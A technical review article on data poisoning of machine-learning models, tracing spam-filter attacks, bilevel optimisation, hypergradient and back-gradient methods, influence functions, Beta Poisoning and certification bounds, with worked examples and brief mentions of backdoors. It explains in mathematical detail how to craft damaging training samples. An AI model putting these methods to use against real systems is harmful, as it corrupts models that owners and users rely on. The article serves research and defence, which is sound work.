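# Data poisoning attacks on machine learning: bilevel optimisation, generative models and clean-label feature collisions

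## Training data, attackers and the main kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some training examples, the owner unknowingly trains on them, and the resulting model fails in a way that suits the attacker. Security researchers began studying such attacks in the mid-2000s, targeting spam filters and computer-worm detectors. Most later work concerns image classifiers, partly because an attacker can change pixels by amounts too small to notice.

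### How a classifier learns

Nearly all of this research is about supervised learning. The owner has a training set of $n$ examples, each a pair $(x_i, y_i)$: an input, such as a photograph, and a label, such as "stop sign". The model is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its weights. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from the label, and training searches for weights that make the average loss small:

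$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

To train a neural network, the training program computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, moves the weights slightly that way ($\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, with a small step size $\eta$), and repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of examples at once. Poisoning is possible because the gradient is an average with one term per example, and the procedure cannot tell which terms come from poisoned examples. Someone who controls one example in a hundred controls one term in a hundred, and that term may be unusual in size or direction.

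In a network that classifies images, the layers before the last one form the feature extractor, $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers. The last layer gives each class $k$ a score $w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in feature space, the space of those numbers, however complicated it would be in pixel space. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, illustrate the consequence with a street-sign classifier in which a line separates stop signs from speed limits. A few well-placed poison samples (training examples that the attacker made or altered) rotate the line until some stop signs lie on the wrong side.

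A model's owner can train all its layers from random starting weights, which is called training from scratch. Transfer learning takes less computation. The owner downloads a feature extractor that someone else has trained, then trains only the last layer, or lightly retrains everything, on a smaller dataset. If the extractor is public, an attacker can download it too and compute exactly where any image lands in feature space. When the victim trains from scratch, the extractor does not yet exist when the attacker makes the poison, and it keeps changing throughout training.

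### Where outsiders get in

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who build datasets take in data from outsiders, whom ordinary computer security is meant to keep out. An attacker can leave corrupted data on the web for a crawler to collect, or send it directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. In federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model, each participant fully controls the data and labels on their own device. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds open-source datasets and third-party data vendors to the possible sources of poisoned data. Attackers can also tamper with labels, because labelling is slow and expensive and many organisations outsource it.

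*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, records three real cases of poisoning. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had taught it offensive language. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, so that the service misclassified it. All three systems learned continuously from data that strangers sent them. As described, the attackers relied on volume and near-copies rather than the carefully computed samples common in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world.

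Data poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input to the trained model, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph so that the model misclassifies it. It also differs from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the weights directly.

### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

The three published surveys and the NIST taxonomy classify attacks by much the same criteria. Their agreement means slightly less than it would if they were fully independent, because Oprea is an author of both *Wild Patterns Reloaded* and the NIST document, which acknowledges the survey as the model for its treatment of poisoning.

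An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy on test data in general. NIST calls this "availability poisoning", and Zhao and colleagues call it "untargeted". If the attack succeeds, anyone who monitors the model's accuracy will see it drop. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input, the target image, which the attacker does not alter. Accuracy on other inputs can stay the same, in which case routine testing does not reveal the attack.

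A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave on any input that contains a chosen trigger. BadNets, the first such attack, added a small patch to some of the training images in 2017 and relabelled those images as a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Later triggers include patterns blended across the whole image and real objects such as sunglasses. Unlike the other attacks, a backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the input at test time.

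Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack aimed at privacy. Vassilev and colleagues have since cited work in which poisoned data helps an attacker infer facts about the rest of the training set.

The white-box setting assumes the most knowledge, with the attacker knowing the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives defenders a worst case to test against. An attacker with partial knowledge collects similar data, trains a surrogate model, computes the poison against it and hopes that the poison transfers to the real model. Cinà and colleagues call these surrogate attacks "black-box", while NIST uses "grey-box" for most such cases and reserves "black-box" for attackers who know almost nothing. Targeted attacks also require knowledge of the target itself, since poison made for one photograph should not be expected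 to work on another of the same object.

Control over labels changes the problem most. An attacker who can set labels can easily mount a targeted attack by inserting several mislabelled examples that resemble the target, and the model will learn the error. Researchers have therefore concentrated on clean-label attacks, whose poison samples carry the label an honest annotator would give them. This restriction is realistic because attackers can often supply data without controlling its label. For example, anyone can upload a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus engines assign its label. In clean-label attacks on images, the attacker starts with an ordinary picture, called the base image, and changes it only within a perturbation budget. This is commonly a limit per pixel, such as 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

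The last quantity is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Cinà and colleagues count up to 10% as small and up to 30% as medium. These thresholds are lenient for data collected from the whole web, since 10% of a million images is 100,000.

### Label flipping and the other families

In label flipping, the simplest method, the attacker changes some labels and leaves the inputs as they are. According to Cinà and colleagues, the first such attacks targeted support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Flipping labels at random did far less damage than flipping the most damaging set, but finding that set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 labels out of 100, and a strict test of each would mean retraining the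 model, so attackers use heuristics instead. Even then, Vassilev and colleagues caution, attackers may need to flip labels on a large share of the data to lower overall accuracy.

The table sets label flipping beside the other families.

| Family | What the attacker alters | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Labels only | For random flips, nothing about the model; for well-chosen flips, the learner or a surrogate |
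| Bilevel optimisation | Inputs, sometimes labels too, chosen by calculating their effect through training | The training procedure and data, or surrogates for them |
| Influence functions | Inputs, guided by an estimate of how strongly each example affects a prediction | The trained model's weights and gradients, and the training data |
| Generative models | Inputs, which a separately trained network produces or perturbs | The victim model or a surrogate, while training the generator |
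| Feature collision | Inputs, slightly, so that they resemble the target in feature space; labels stay correct | The target image, and the victim's feature extractor or a similar one |
| Backdoors | Training inputs, by adding a trigger, and often their labels; later the test input as well | For a simple patch, nothing about the model |

These rows overlap. Goldblum and colleagues argue that poisoning is always fundamentally a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem (choose the poison) with another inside it (train the model on the result), and that the other methods are shortcuts to a solution. Generative models fit that description well, because their inventors wanted to avoid solving the computationally demanding problem again for every sample. A backdoor is a goal rather than a method, and attackers have planted backdoors by bilevel optimisation and by feature collision. Zhao and colleagues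 describe one that works through labels alone.

### Spam filters, 2004 to 2008

The history begins with an attack on spam filters in early 2004. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, was looking for ways to get past filters that judge a message by its words. *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (Slashdot, 2004), relaying a BBC article, reports that he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with random words added to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train an "evil" filter, which gradually learned the best words to add. A day later, in a mailing-list post titled *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) attributed the weakness to the filters being "naive", meaning that they accept a word typical of good mail ("ham") wherever it appears in the message. The added words changed the incoming message but not the victim's training data, so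 the attack was evasion rather than poisoning, although it is still called "Bayesian poisoning".

The idea also did not carry over reliably to other filters. The same year, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu padded one short spam message with common English words and ran 1,000 variants at each length through two filters. With 100 words added, SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate. CRM114 let none through at any length, and its median spam score rose as the padding grew. One source message is limited evidence, as Wittel and Wu acknowledged when they called for a larger test.

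The surveys disagree about who first attacked training data. Vassilev and colleagues credit a 2006 attack on a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, while Zhao and colleagues credit Barreno and co-authors. The clearest early demonstration was *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, published in 2008 by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues. They assumed that the attacker could send emails that the victim would later use for training, and that these emails would always be labelled as spam. This would now be called a clean-label attack, because the emails really were spam.

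SpamBayes gives each word a raw spam score that depends on two fractions: $s$, the fraction of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h$, the fraction of ham messages that do:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

In a spam filter trained on 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in 10 good messages and 1 spam message has a score of 1/11, or 0.09. Adding 101 spam messages that all contain the word to the training data raises its score to 0.91. SpamBayes smooths these scores and combines the most informative ones to classify a message. Poisoning one word doesn't change the scores of the others, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message containing it, so the best poison is a message that contains every word.

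Nelson and colleagues used an indiscriminate "dictionary attack" on a spam filter, packing each message with either 98,568 dictionary words or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet newsgroups. The Usenet list, which includes slang and misspellings, did more harm. With 101 such messages against a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter marked so much good mail as spam or "unsure" that most users would have gained nothing from using it. The percentage somewhat understates the size of the attack because the emails were enormous. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine mail together.

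They also tried a focused attack, meant to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words that the email will contain and sends spam full of them. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets, though there were only 20 targets.

Practitioners were not much alarmed. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, thought the work very similar to a technical report from 2004 and had not seen spammers use such attacks. The Gmail campaigns came some years later. Nelson and colleagues expected other filters built on the same algorithm to be vulnerable, but the method of including every word depends on a learner that scores each word separately. In a support vector machine or a neural network, one new example can shift the boundary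 for many inputs at once, so the attacker has to calculate where to put it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, published in 2012, addressed that calculation. It counted only attacks on simple anomaly detectors as earlier poisoning research, leaving out the work on spam filters.

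## 2012–2017: poisoning as an optimisation problem with training inside it

To place a harmful training example well, an attacker has to know how changing it slightly would change the trained model. The obvious way to find out is to retrain the model. Between 2012 and 2017, researchers treated poisoning as an optimisation problem with model training as an inner step, and most of the difficulty lay in differentiating through that step.

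### The bilevel problem

Let $D$ be the genuine training set, $P$ the attacker's poison samples, and $V$ a set of genuine examples that the attacker holds back to measure the damage. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker solves

$$\max_{P \in \Phi}\; A\big(\hat\theta(P)\big), \qquad A(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in V} \ell\big(f(x;\theta),\, y\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(P) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; F(\theta, P), \qquad F(\theta,P) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D\,\cup\, P} \ell\big(f(x;\theta),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

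The second line is the inner level, where the owner trains the model on clean data plus poison. Its last term is a regularisation penalty, which discourages large weights. The first line is the outer level, where the attacker picks poison from a permitted set $\Phi$, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, to maximise the loss on held-out data. Poison samples appear in $F$ but not in $A$, so they affect $A$ only through the weights.

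In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues adapted the formulation to let the attacker choose which errors the model makes. The attacker relabels the examples in $V$ with the wrong labels the model is meant to predict, then minimises the loss on them. In a targeted attack, $V$ contains only the target image.

In early attacks, the attacker simplified the problem by choosing each poison sample's label beforehand, because a label can't change by a small amount, and by adjusting one sample at a time while keeping the others fixed. Even so, trial and error takes a lot of computation. For a 784-pixel image, testing a small change to each pixel takes 784 training runs, and this gives only one step in a good direction.

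### The hypergradient of a convex learner

The hypergradient is the derivative of the attacker's objective $A$ with respect to the poison sample $x_p$, accounting for how $x_p$ changes the trained model. It gives the effects of all 784 nudges using only one trained model. The derivation takes a few lines for a convex learner, whose training objective is bowl-shaped.

At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero, so the trained weights satisfy an equation, the optimality condition:

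$$\nabla_\theta F\big(\hat\theta(x_p),\, x_p\big) = 0$$

This equation can stand in for the whole training run. If $x_p$ moves slightly, the weights must move too, in such a way that the slope stays at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_p$ gives

$$M + H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_p} = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2_\theta F, \quad M = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_p}\nabla_\theta F$$

Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, and $M$ measures how strongly a movement of the poison pushes on each weight. The implicit function theorem guarantees that the weights vary smoothly with $x_p$ as long as $H$ has an inverse, which a positive penalty $\lambda$ ensures for a smooth convex loss. Solving for the derivative and applying the chain rule yields the hypergradient:

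$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_p} = -H^{-1}M, \qquad \frac{dA}{dx_p} = -M^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta A$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta A$ is the direction in which a change of weights would hurt the model most. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for the curvature of the training loss, since the weights move easily in directions where it curves gently and barely at all where it curves sharply. The attacker trains the model, computes the hypergradient, moves the poison a small distance along it, moves it back into $\Phi$ if it has left, and repeats until the held-out loss stops rising.

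### A worked example with one weight

Suppose the model is $y = wx$, the loss is the squared error, the penalty is $1\cdot w^2$, and the training data are (1, 1) and (2, 2). The owner minimises $(w-1)^2 + (2w-2)^2 + w^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $6w = 5$, so $w = 5/6$. Without the penalty, $w$ would be 1.

The attacker adds a point with label −1 at position $x$, which adds $(xw+1)^2$ to the owner's objective. The optimality condition becomes

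$$(6 + x^2)\,w = 5 - x$$

With the poison at $x = 1$, training gives $w = 4/7$. The second derivative of the objective is $H = 12 + 2x^2 = 14$, and $M = 4xw + 2 = 30/7$, so $dw/dx = -15/49$, or about −0.31. Moving the poison to the right therefore reduces $w$ further.

Suppose the held-out data is the single point (1, 1), on which the loss is $(w-1)^2$. The poison has raised this loss from 0.028 to 0.184. Its derivative with respect to $w$ is $2(w-1) = -6/7$, so the hypergradient is $(-6/7)\times(-15/49) \approx 0.262$. Because the hypergradient is positive, the attacker moves the poison point to the right. At $x = 2$, the model has $w = 0.3$ and the held-out loss is 0.49, slightly more than the 0.446 predicted by linear extrapolation.

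In this example, gradient ascent can also stop at a poor local maximum. Suppose $x$ must stay between −3 and 3. An attacker who starts at $x = 1$ and follows the hypergradient ends at $x = 3$, where the loss is 0.751. An attacker who starts at $x = -1$, where the hypergradient is negative, ends at $x = -3$, where the loss is only 0.218. Both end points are local maxima. The attacker's problem is non-convex even though the training problem is convex, and gradient ascent from a single starting point can reach less than a third of the maximum loss.

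### Support vector machines, 2012

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, applied this programme to a real learner. A trained support vector machine divides its training examples into three groups: those exactly on the margin around the boundary, those inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and those classified so safely that deleting them would not change the solution. As long as no example switches groups, the solution varies smoothly with the poison, and a small system of linear equations, involving only the examples on the margin, gives the derivative. The attack therefore moves the poison in short fixed steps and updates the solution after each one. If the poison enters the safely classified group, it loses all influence and the attack stalls.

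The method needs only dot products between inputs, so it also works for support vector machines that use kernels (functions that replace the dot product with another measure of similarity) to produce curved boundaries. Earlier attacks on kernel methods found a harmful point in feature space, but the attacker then had to find an actual input that maps to that point.

The main experiment trained a linear classifier to tell two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0). The classifier had 100 training images, and the attacker used another 500 to measure damage. The attack copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, then altered its pixels. In the runs shown, a single poison sample raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a random label flip, and most of the increase came afterwards, from the optimisation. The finished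 images looked like blends of the two digits. For example, the foot of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until it resembled a 1.

These figures come from illustrative runs. When Biggio and colleagues averaged over many random training sets, the error varied widely, which they attributed to the small samples. The attacker also knew the entire training set. Still, one image in 101, about 1% of the data, did more damage than a defender would have expected.

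### Other convex learners

The same derivation works for any learner with a smooth convex objective. Xiao and co-authors applied it in 2015 to LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, linear methods that differ in how they penalise large weights. In tests on detecting malware in PDF files, poisoning severely compromised these methods' feature selection.

Mei and Zhu (2015) generalised the approach to convex learners with a squared penalty on the weights, including support vector machines, logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) and linear regression. Their attacker starts with a model it wants the owner to learn, then looks for the smallest changes to the training data that would produce it. The idea came from machine teaching, the study of how to choose examples that lead a learner to a given answer. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic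 Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, point out that the logistic-regression test used a single dataset of emails, Spambase, and artificial target weights. The test showed that the procedure could steer a model close to chosen weights, but it did not rule out a smaller set of changes with the same effect. Suya and co-authors later proved, for attacks of this kind, a lower bound on the number of poison samples needed to reach a given target model.

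In linear regression the model predicts a number instead of a class, and the attacker tries to cause large errors in its predictions. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, describe their work as the first systematic study of poisoning for these models, although Xiao's group had already attacked regression methods used for feature selection. They designed an optimisation attack for linear regression and tested it on data from health care, loan assessment and real estate. They also proposed a fast statistical attack that needs little knowledge of the training process, an early sign that the full optimisation might not always be worth the extra computation.

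Increasing the penalty on large weights makes the model more stable under poisoning but less able to fit the data. In the one-weight example, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 cuts the shift that the poison causes at $x = 1$ from 0.26 to 0.14, but it also lowers the clean model's weight to $w = 0.5$, where the held-out loss is 0.25 even without an attack. Most attacks treated $\lambda$ as fixed. Carnerero-Cano and co-authors let the owner retune it in response to the poison and found, according to Costa and colleagues, that the chosen penalty grew as the attacker added samples, which pushed the weights towards zero.

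### Back-gradient optimisation

For a neural network, the derivation fails at its first step. Owners usually stop training before the slope reaches zero, so the optimality condition doesn't hold. The objective also has many local minima instead of one. Size is another obstacle, because with $p$ weights, $H$ has $p^2$ entries and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. A logistic regression that sorts MNIST images into ten digits has 7,850 weights, and its Hessian fits in about 250 megabytes. The modest network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has over 450,000 weights, so its Hessian would need about 800 gigabytes.

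They dropped the optimality condition and differentiated the training procedure itself. Gradient descent is a chain of $T$ small updates, each of which depends on the poison and the previous weights, so the chain rule can carry the derivative back from the last update to the first, even if training hasn't finished. In the one-weight example, with the poison at $x = 1$, a step size of 0.05 and an initial weight of $w = 0$, three updates give $w = 0.4$, 0.52 and 0.556. The hypergradient through those three steps is 0.237, already 90% of the exact value.

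The chain rule needs the weights at every step, though, and storing them all takes $T$ times the memory of the model. Back-gradient optimisation, a technique borrowed from work on tuning training settings automatically, avoids this by running gradient descent in reverse. It starts from the final weights and undoes one update at a time, computing the derivatives as it goes. Memory stays at a few copies of the model however long the run, and computing time grows in proportion to $T$. The reversal is approximate, because undoing an update exactly requires the gradient at the earlier weights, which the attacker hasn't stored. The published algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights instead. In the example, stepping back from 0.556 gives 0.545 instead of 0.52, and smaller steps reduce the error.

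The attack worked against small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues added up to 20 poison samples to training sets of 100 examples, one drawn from Spambase and one from a set of ransomware programs. When the attacker controlled 15% of the Spambase training data, the error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a network with ten hidden units. They then attacked a logistic regression model trained on 1,000 MNIST images to recognise all ten digits. With less than 6% poison in the training data, the error rate almost doubled, far more than with random label flips. When the attacker wanted only to have 8s misread as 3s, less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to about 50% and barely affected the other digits.

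Poison also transferred between models, though unevenly. Samples computed against one linear classifier did similar damage to another, and somewhat less to the small network. Samples computed against the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on a larger, convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time. They trained it on 1,000 images to distinguish three digits. Ten poison samples, optimised through all its layers, raised the error only slightly and not significantly, whereas the attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. Poison made against logistic regression had no effect on the network. The researchers suggested that deep networks may be more resilient, at least to very small amounts of poison. The attack may instead have got stuck in a poor local maximum,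 as in the one-weight example, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang took another route in 2017 with influence functions, an older tool from statistics for asking how much a fitted model depends on each data point. Suppose the owner has trained on clean data and reached weights $\hat\theta$. An extra example $z$ would pull the weights along its own gradient, and the curvature of the training objective resists. To a first approximation the held-out loss changes by

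$$\Delta A \approx -\,\nabla_\theta A^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The formula requires no retraining. For a small change to an example already in the training set, the last factor becomes $M$ times the change, and the formula turns into the hypergradient derived above. Influence functions and the earlier attacks on convex learners therefore use the same mathematics.

The approximation is accurate for small changes but poor for large ones. In the one-weight example, adding the poison at $x = 1$ gives an estimated $w$ of 0.528, against a true value of 0.571. At $x = 2$ the estimate is −0.056 and the true value is 0.3. The error arises because the estimate uses only the curvature of the clean objective, while the poison adds its own curvature, which increases the further it lies from the origin. The estimate is therefore least accurate for the unusually powerful examples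 an attacker wants, and the attacker has to recompute it as the poison moves.

Koh and Liang also avoided building the Hessian. An attacker needs only the product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta A$, which an iterative solver can find from products of $H$ with a vector $v$, and each of those takes about two gradient calculations:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta F(\theta + \epsilon v) - \nabla_\theta F(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

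This reduces memory from $p^2$ to a few multiples of $p$, but the result is still unreliable unless the weights are very close to a minimum. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, Koh and Liang met this condition by keeping the feature extractor fixed and attacking a two-class logistic regression trained on its output. This is transfer learning, and it makes the training problem convex again, as in 2012, but in the space of extracted features. Their poisoned images looked the same as the originals, unlike the blended digits of 2012.

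The table sets out the costs for a model with $p$ weights and a training run of $T$ steps.

| Way of computing the hypergradient | Condition on training | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert the Hessian | Must reach a minimum | $p^2$ | $p^3$ |
| Influence functions with an iterative solver | Must reach a minimum | A few times $p$ | About two gradients over the training set per solver step |
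| Differentiate through training, storing every step | Smooth updates; may stop early | $T \times p$ | Proportional to $T$ |
| Back-gradient optimisation | Smooth, reversible updates; may stop early | A few times $p$ | Proportional to $T$ |

For large networks, the obstacle was now time rather than memory. Each entry in the last column covers one hypergradient for one poison sample, and the attacker needs a new one after every move. To poison 1% of a set of 50,000 images, with two passes over the 500 samples and ten moves per sample in each pass, back-gradient optimisation would take 10,000 training runs, forwards and backwards. Cutting each run short saves time, but the poison is then tuned to the early part of training, while the victim trains for much longer and from different random weights. Influence functions avoid the training runs but rely on an assumption that holds for the last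 layer of a network and not for the whole network. From 2020 on, MetaPoison and gradient matching used coarser approximations to make attacks on full networks practical.

### A cheaper heuristic for linear classifiers

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Hammer and the Nut* that attackers do not need bilevel optimisation to poison linear classifiers, although Biggio had helped to invent this method of attack.

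Their attack, Beta Poisoning, rests on a simple weakness. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, so if examples labelled "ship" turn up in the middle of the frogs, no boundary fits both. The attacker picks a class to damage, $t$, finds the place where its examples lie most densely, and puts poison there with another class's label. To measure density, the attacker adds up a bell-shaped bump around each held-out example of the class:

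$$\text{density}(x_p) = \frac{1}{|V_t|}\sum_{x \in V_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p - x\rVert^2}{h}\right)$$

where $h$ is the average distance between examples. The formula contains no model, so there is no training inside the problem, and the attacker needs neither the victim's weights nor its training set. A second trick shrinks the search. Each poison sample is a weighted mixture of a few real examples, and the attacker adjusts only the mixing weights $\beta$, which gave the attack its name. For MNIST 15 weights were enough in place of 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 30 replaced 3,072 colour values.

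Cinà and colleagues compared run times with bilevel attacks when poison made up 20% of the training data. The figures below are for the stronger of two regularisation settings.

| Classifier and task | Bilevel attack | Beta Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits 4 and 0 | 123 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 s | 11 s |
| Support vector machine, frogs and ships | 116 s | 7 s |
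| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 s | 9 s |

In the last row, computing time falls from under five hours to nine seconds. The faster attack did comparable damage, and sometimes more when the victim used weak regularisation. In a two-dimensional illustration, the optimal position under the bilevel problem was far from the data, while the heuristic chose a dense region, but both attacks worked.

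The result is convincing for its narrow setting. With 20% poison, an attack can succeed even if each poisoned point has little effect, whereas the 2012 attack worked with a single image. The bilevel attacks in the comparison were also local searches, so where Beta Poisoning beats them, it shows that they missed the optimum, not that the bilevel formulation is flawed. The heuristic depends on the victim being linear, because a flexible model can fit the poison within a small region and classify everything else as before.

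The shortcut also makes the poison samples detectable. Each sample is moved towards the same peak of density, so they cluster near the average of the class under attack. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, built four filters that exploit this. One flags any example that is unusually close to its nearest neighbours. Another flags examples that carry one class's label but lie within a set distance of the other class's average. Both identified every poison sample on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without a false alarm. A third, which groups examples by their distance from that average, did nearly as well. The fourth, which compares the majority label among an example's close neighbours with the majority in a wider circle, did worse, and 45% of the examples it flagged on MNIST were genuine.

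The perfect scores are somewhat suspect. Gulciftci and Gursoy tuned each filter's parameters for the highest accuracy, which a defender could do only by already knowing which samples were poison. They too used 20% poison, enough to form a conspicuous clump. They did not test an attacker who knows about the filters and spreads the poison out, leaving that to later work. Such an attacker would have to make the poison less dense, which might reduce the damage.

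### Looking for the worst possible attack

A defender usually runs an attack on a model to find out how much damage an attacker could do. A local search gives only a lower bound on that damage, and a weak result may mean either that the model is robust or that the search got stuck. To rule out a worse attack, the defender needs an upper bound on the damage from every permitted attack. If the upper bound equals the damage from the best attack found, that attack is globally optimal and the defender knows the worst case exactly. If the bound is 20% higher, the true worst case lies somewhere in that range.

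Costa and colleagues sought such bounds for logistic regression. Their attacker adds a fixed number of samples with fixed labels and chooses their features, each between 0 and 1, to maximise the loss on the clean training data. As in 2012, they replace training with its optimality condition. This is exact because the penalised objective has only one minimum. A general-purpose solver can work on the resulting single-level problem, but the problem contains nonlinear terms that are hard to handle, and the solver's bounds are loose.

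The awkward terms are the classifier's probabilities. For each example, let $t$ be its score with the sign chosen so that a positive value means a mistake. The loss is then $\varphi(t) = \log(1+e^{t})$, and the optimality condition contains its slope, $\alpha = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Costa and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a separate unknown and tie it to $t$ with an inequality from convex analysis:

$$\varphi(t) + \varphi^*(\alpha) - \alpha t \;\ge\; 0, \qquad \varphi^*(\alpha) = \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$$

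The left side is zero only when $\alpha$ has the right value. At $t = 0$, that value is 0.5, while setting $\alpha$ to 0.9 makes the left side 0.37. The left side is never negative, so requiring its sum over all examples to be at most zero makes it zero for every example. A single convex constraint therefore replaces a nonlinear equation for each example. Changing variables from the poison's features to those features multiplied by $\alpha$ then makes the optimality condition linear. The only remaining non-convex terms are products of two unknowns, such as a model weight times one of the new variables.

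The standard way for a solver to handle a product of two unknowns with known ranges is to enclose it between a few flat surfaces. The solver replaces the product with this enclosure, solves the resulting easy problem to get an upper bound, then splits the ranges in two and repeats with tighter enclosures. Given an hour per problem, the open-source solver SCIP reached substantially tighter bounds with the new formulation than with the old one. Proving that an attack was optimal remained difficult. Extra calculations narrowed the ranges for the model's weights to between 18% and 67% of their earlier width, but barely narrowed those for the poison samples, which appear in all the remaining products.

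Searching for an attack, by contrast, took less than a second on seven of the eight datasets, using local search from five random starting points. On a dataset for detecting forged banknotes, the attack lowered test accuracy by 13 percentage points with 5% poison and by 29 points with 20%. On Spambase, accuracy fell by 26 points at 5% poison and barely changed with more, although the loss, which the attacker was trying to maximise, kept rising from about 908 to 998. A certificate for the worst loss is therefore only a rough guide to the worst accuracy. On a breast-cancer dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points at 5% poison. Without tight upper bounds, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between datasets is due to the search.

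Other exact work has the same imbalance between finding and proving. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) computes optimal attacks on linear regression and linear support vector machines. One attack shifts the target values of 50 medical records by up to 0.5 each, and another flips five labels in an artificial two-class dataset. For label flips, it also gives certified accuracies, which are lower bounds on the model's accuracy under any permitted attack. Tighter enclosures improved these certificates but didn't help find the optimal attack.

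Exact answers can also expose faults in older methods that comparing attacks would not reveal. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies attacks on a line fitted to predict the position of a whole-number key in a sorted list. It proves that the best single poison key always lies next to a genuine key, where an existing attack placed it, so checking the neighbours of all genuine keys is enough. If a second key is added in the same greedy way, the pair can be suboptimal. In one example, the greedy attack adds 12 and then 10, while the optimal pair is 37 and 38. The attacks of 2012 and 2017 also moved one sample at a time, though they could move earlier samples again.

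Scale is the main limit on this approach. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala et al., 2025) models an attacker who can change categorical features, such as building type, as well as numerical ones. Changing both did more damage than changing the numerical features alone. But commercial solvers could find the optimal attack only when the data had at most two features of each kind and the attacker added a single sample, so the paper uses a heuristic for larger problems.

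## 2017–2019: outlier filters, and generative models that imitate genuine data

The bilevel attacks of 2012 to 2017 required only that a poison sample be a valid input, and the most damaging sample was often as far from the genuine data as the permitted range allowed. In the one-weight example, the attacker did best at $x = 3$, the edge of that range, although the genuine inputs were 1 and 2. Linear classifiers with many weights behave similarly, because the loss on a mislabelled sample keeps growing as the sample moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary. Distant samples therefore affect the weights most, but they are also the easiest to detect.

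### Filtering by distance

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, proposed a filter that exploits this weakness. The defender checks a small part of the data by hand and sorts these trusted examples by class. Every new example $x$ with label $y$ then gets a score:

$$q(x) = \text{distance from } x \text{ to its } k\text{-th nearest trusted example of class } y$$

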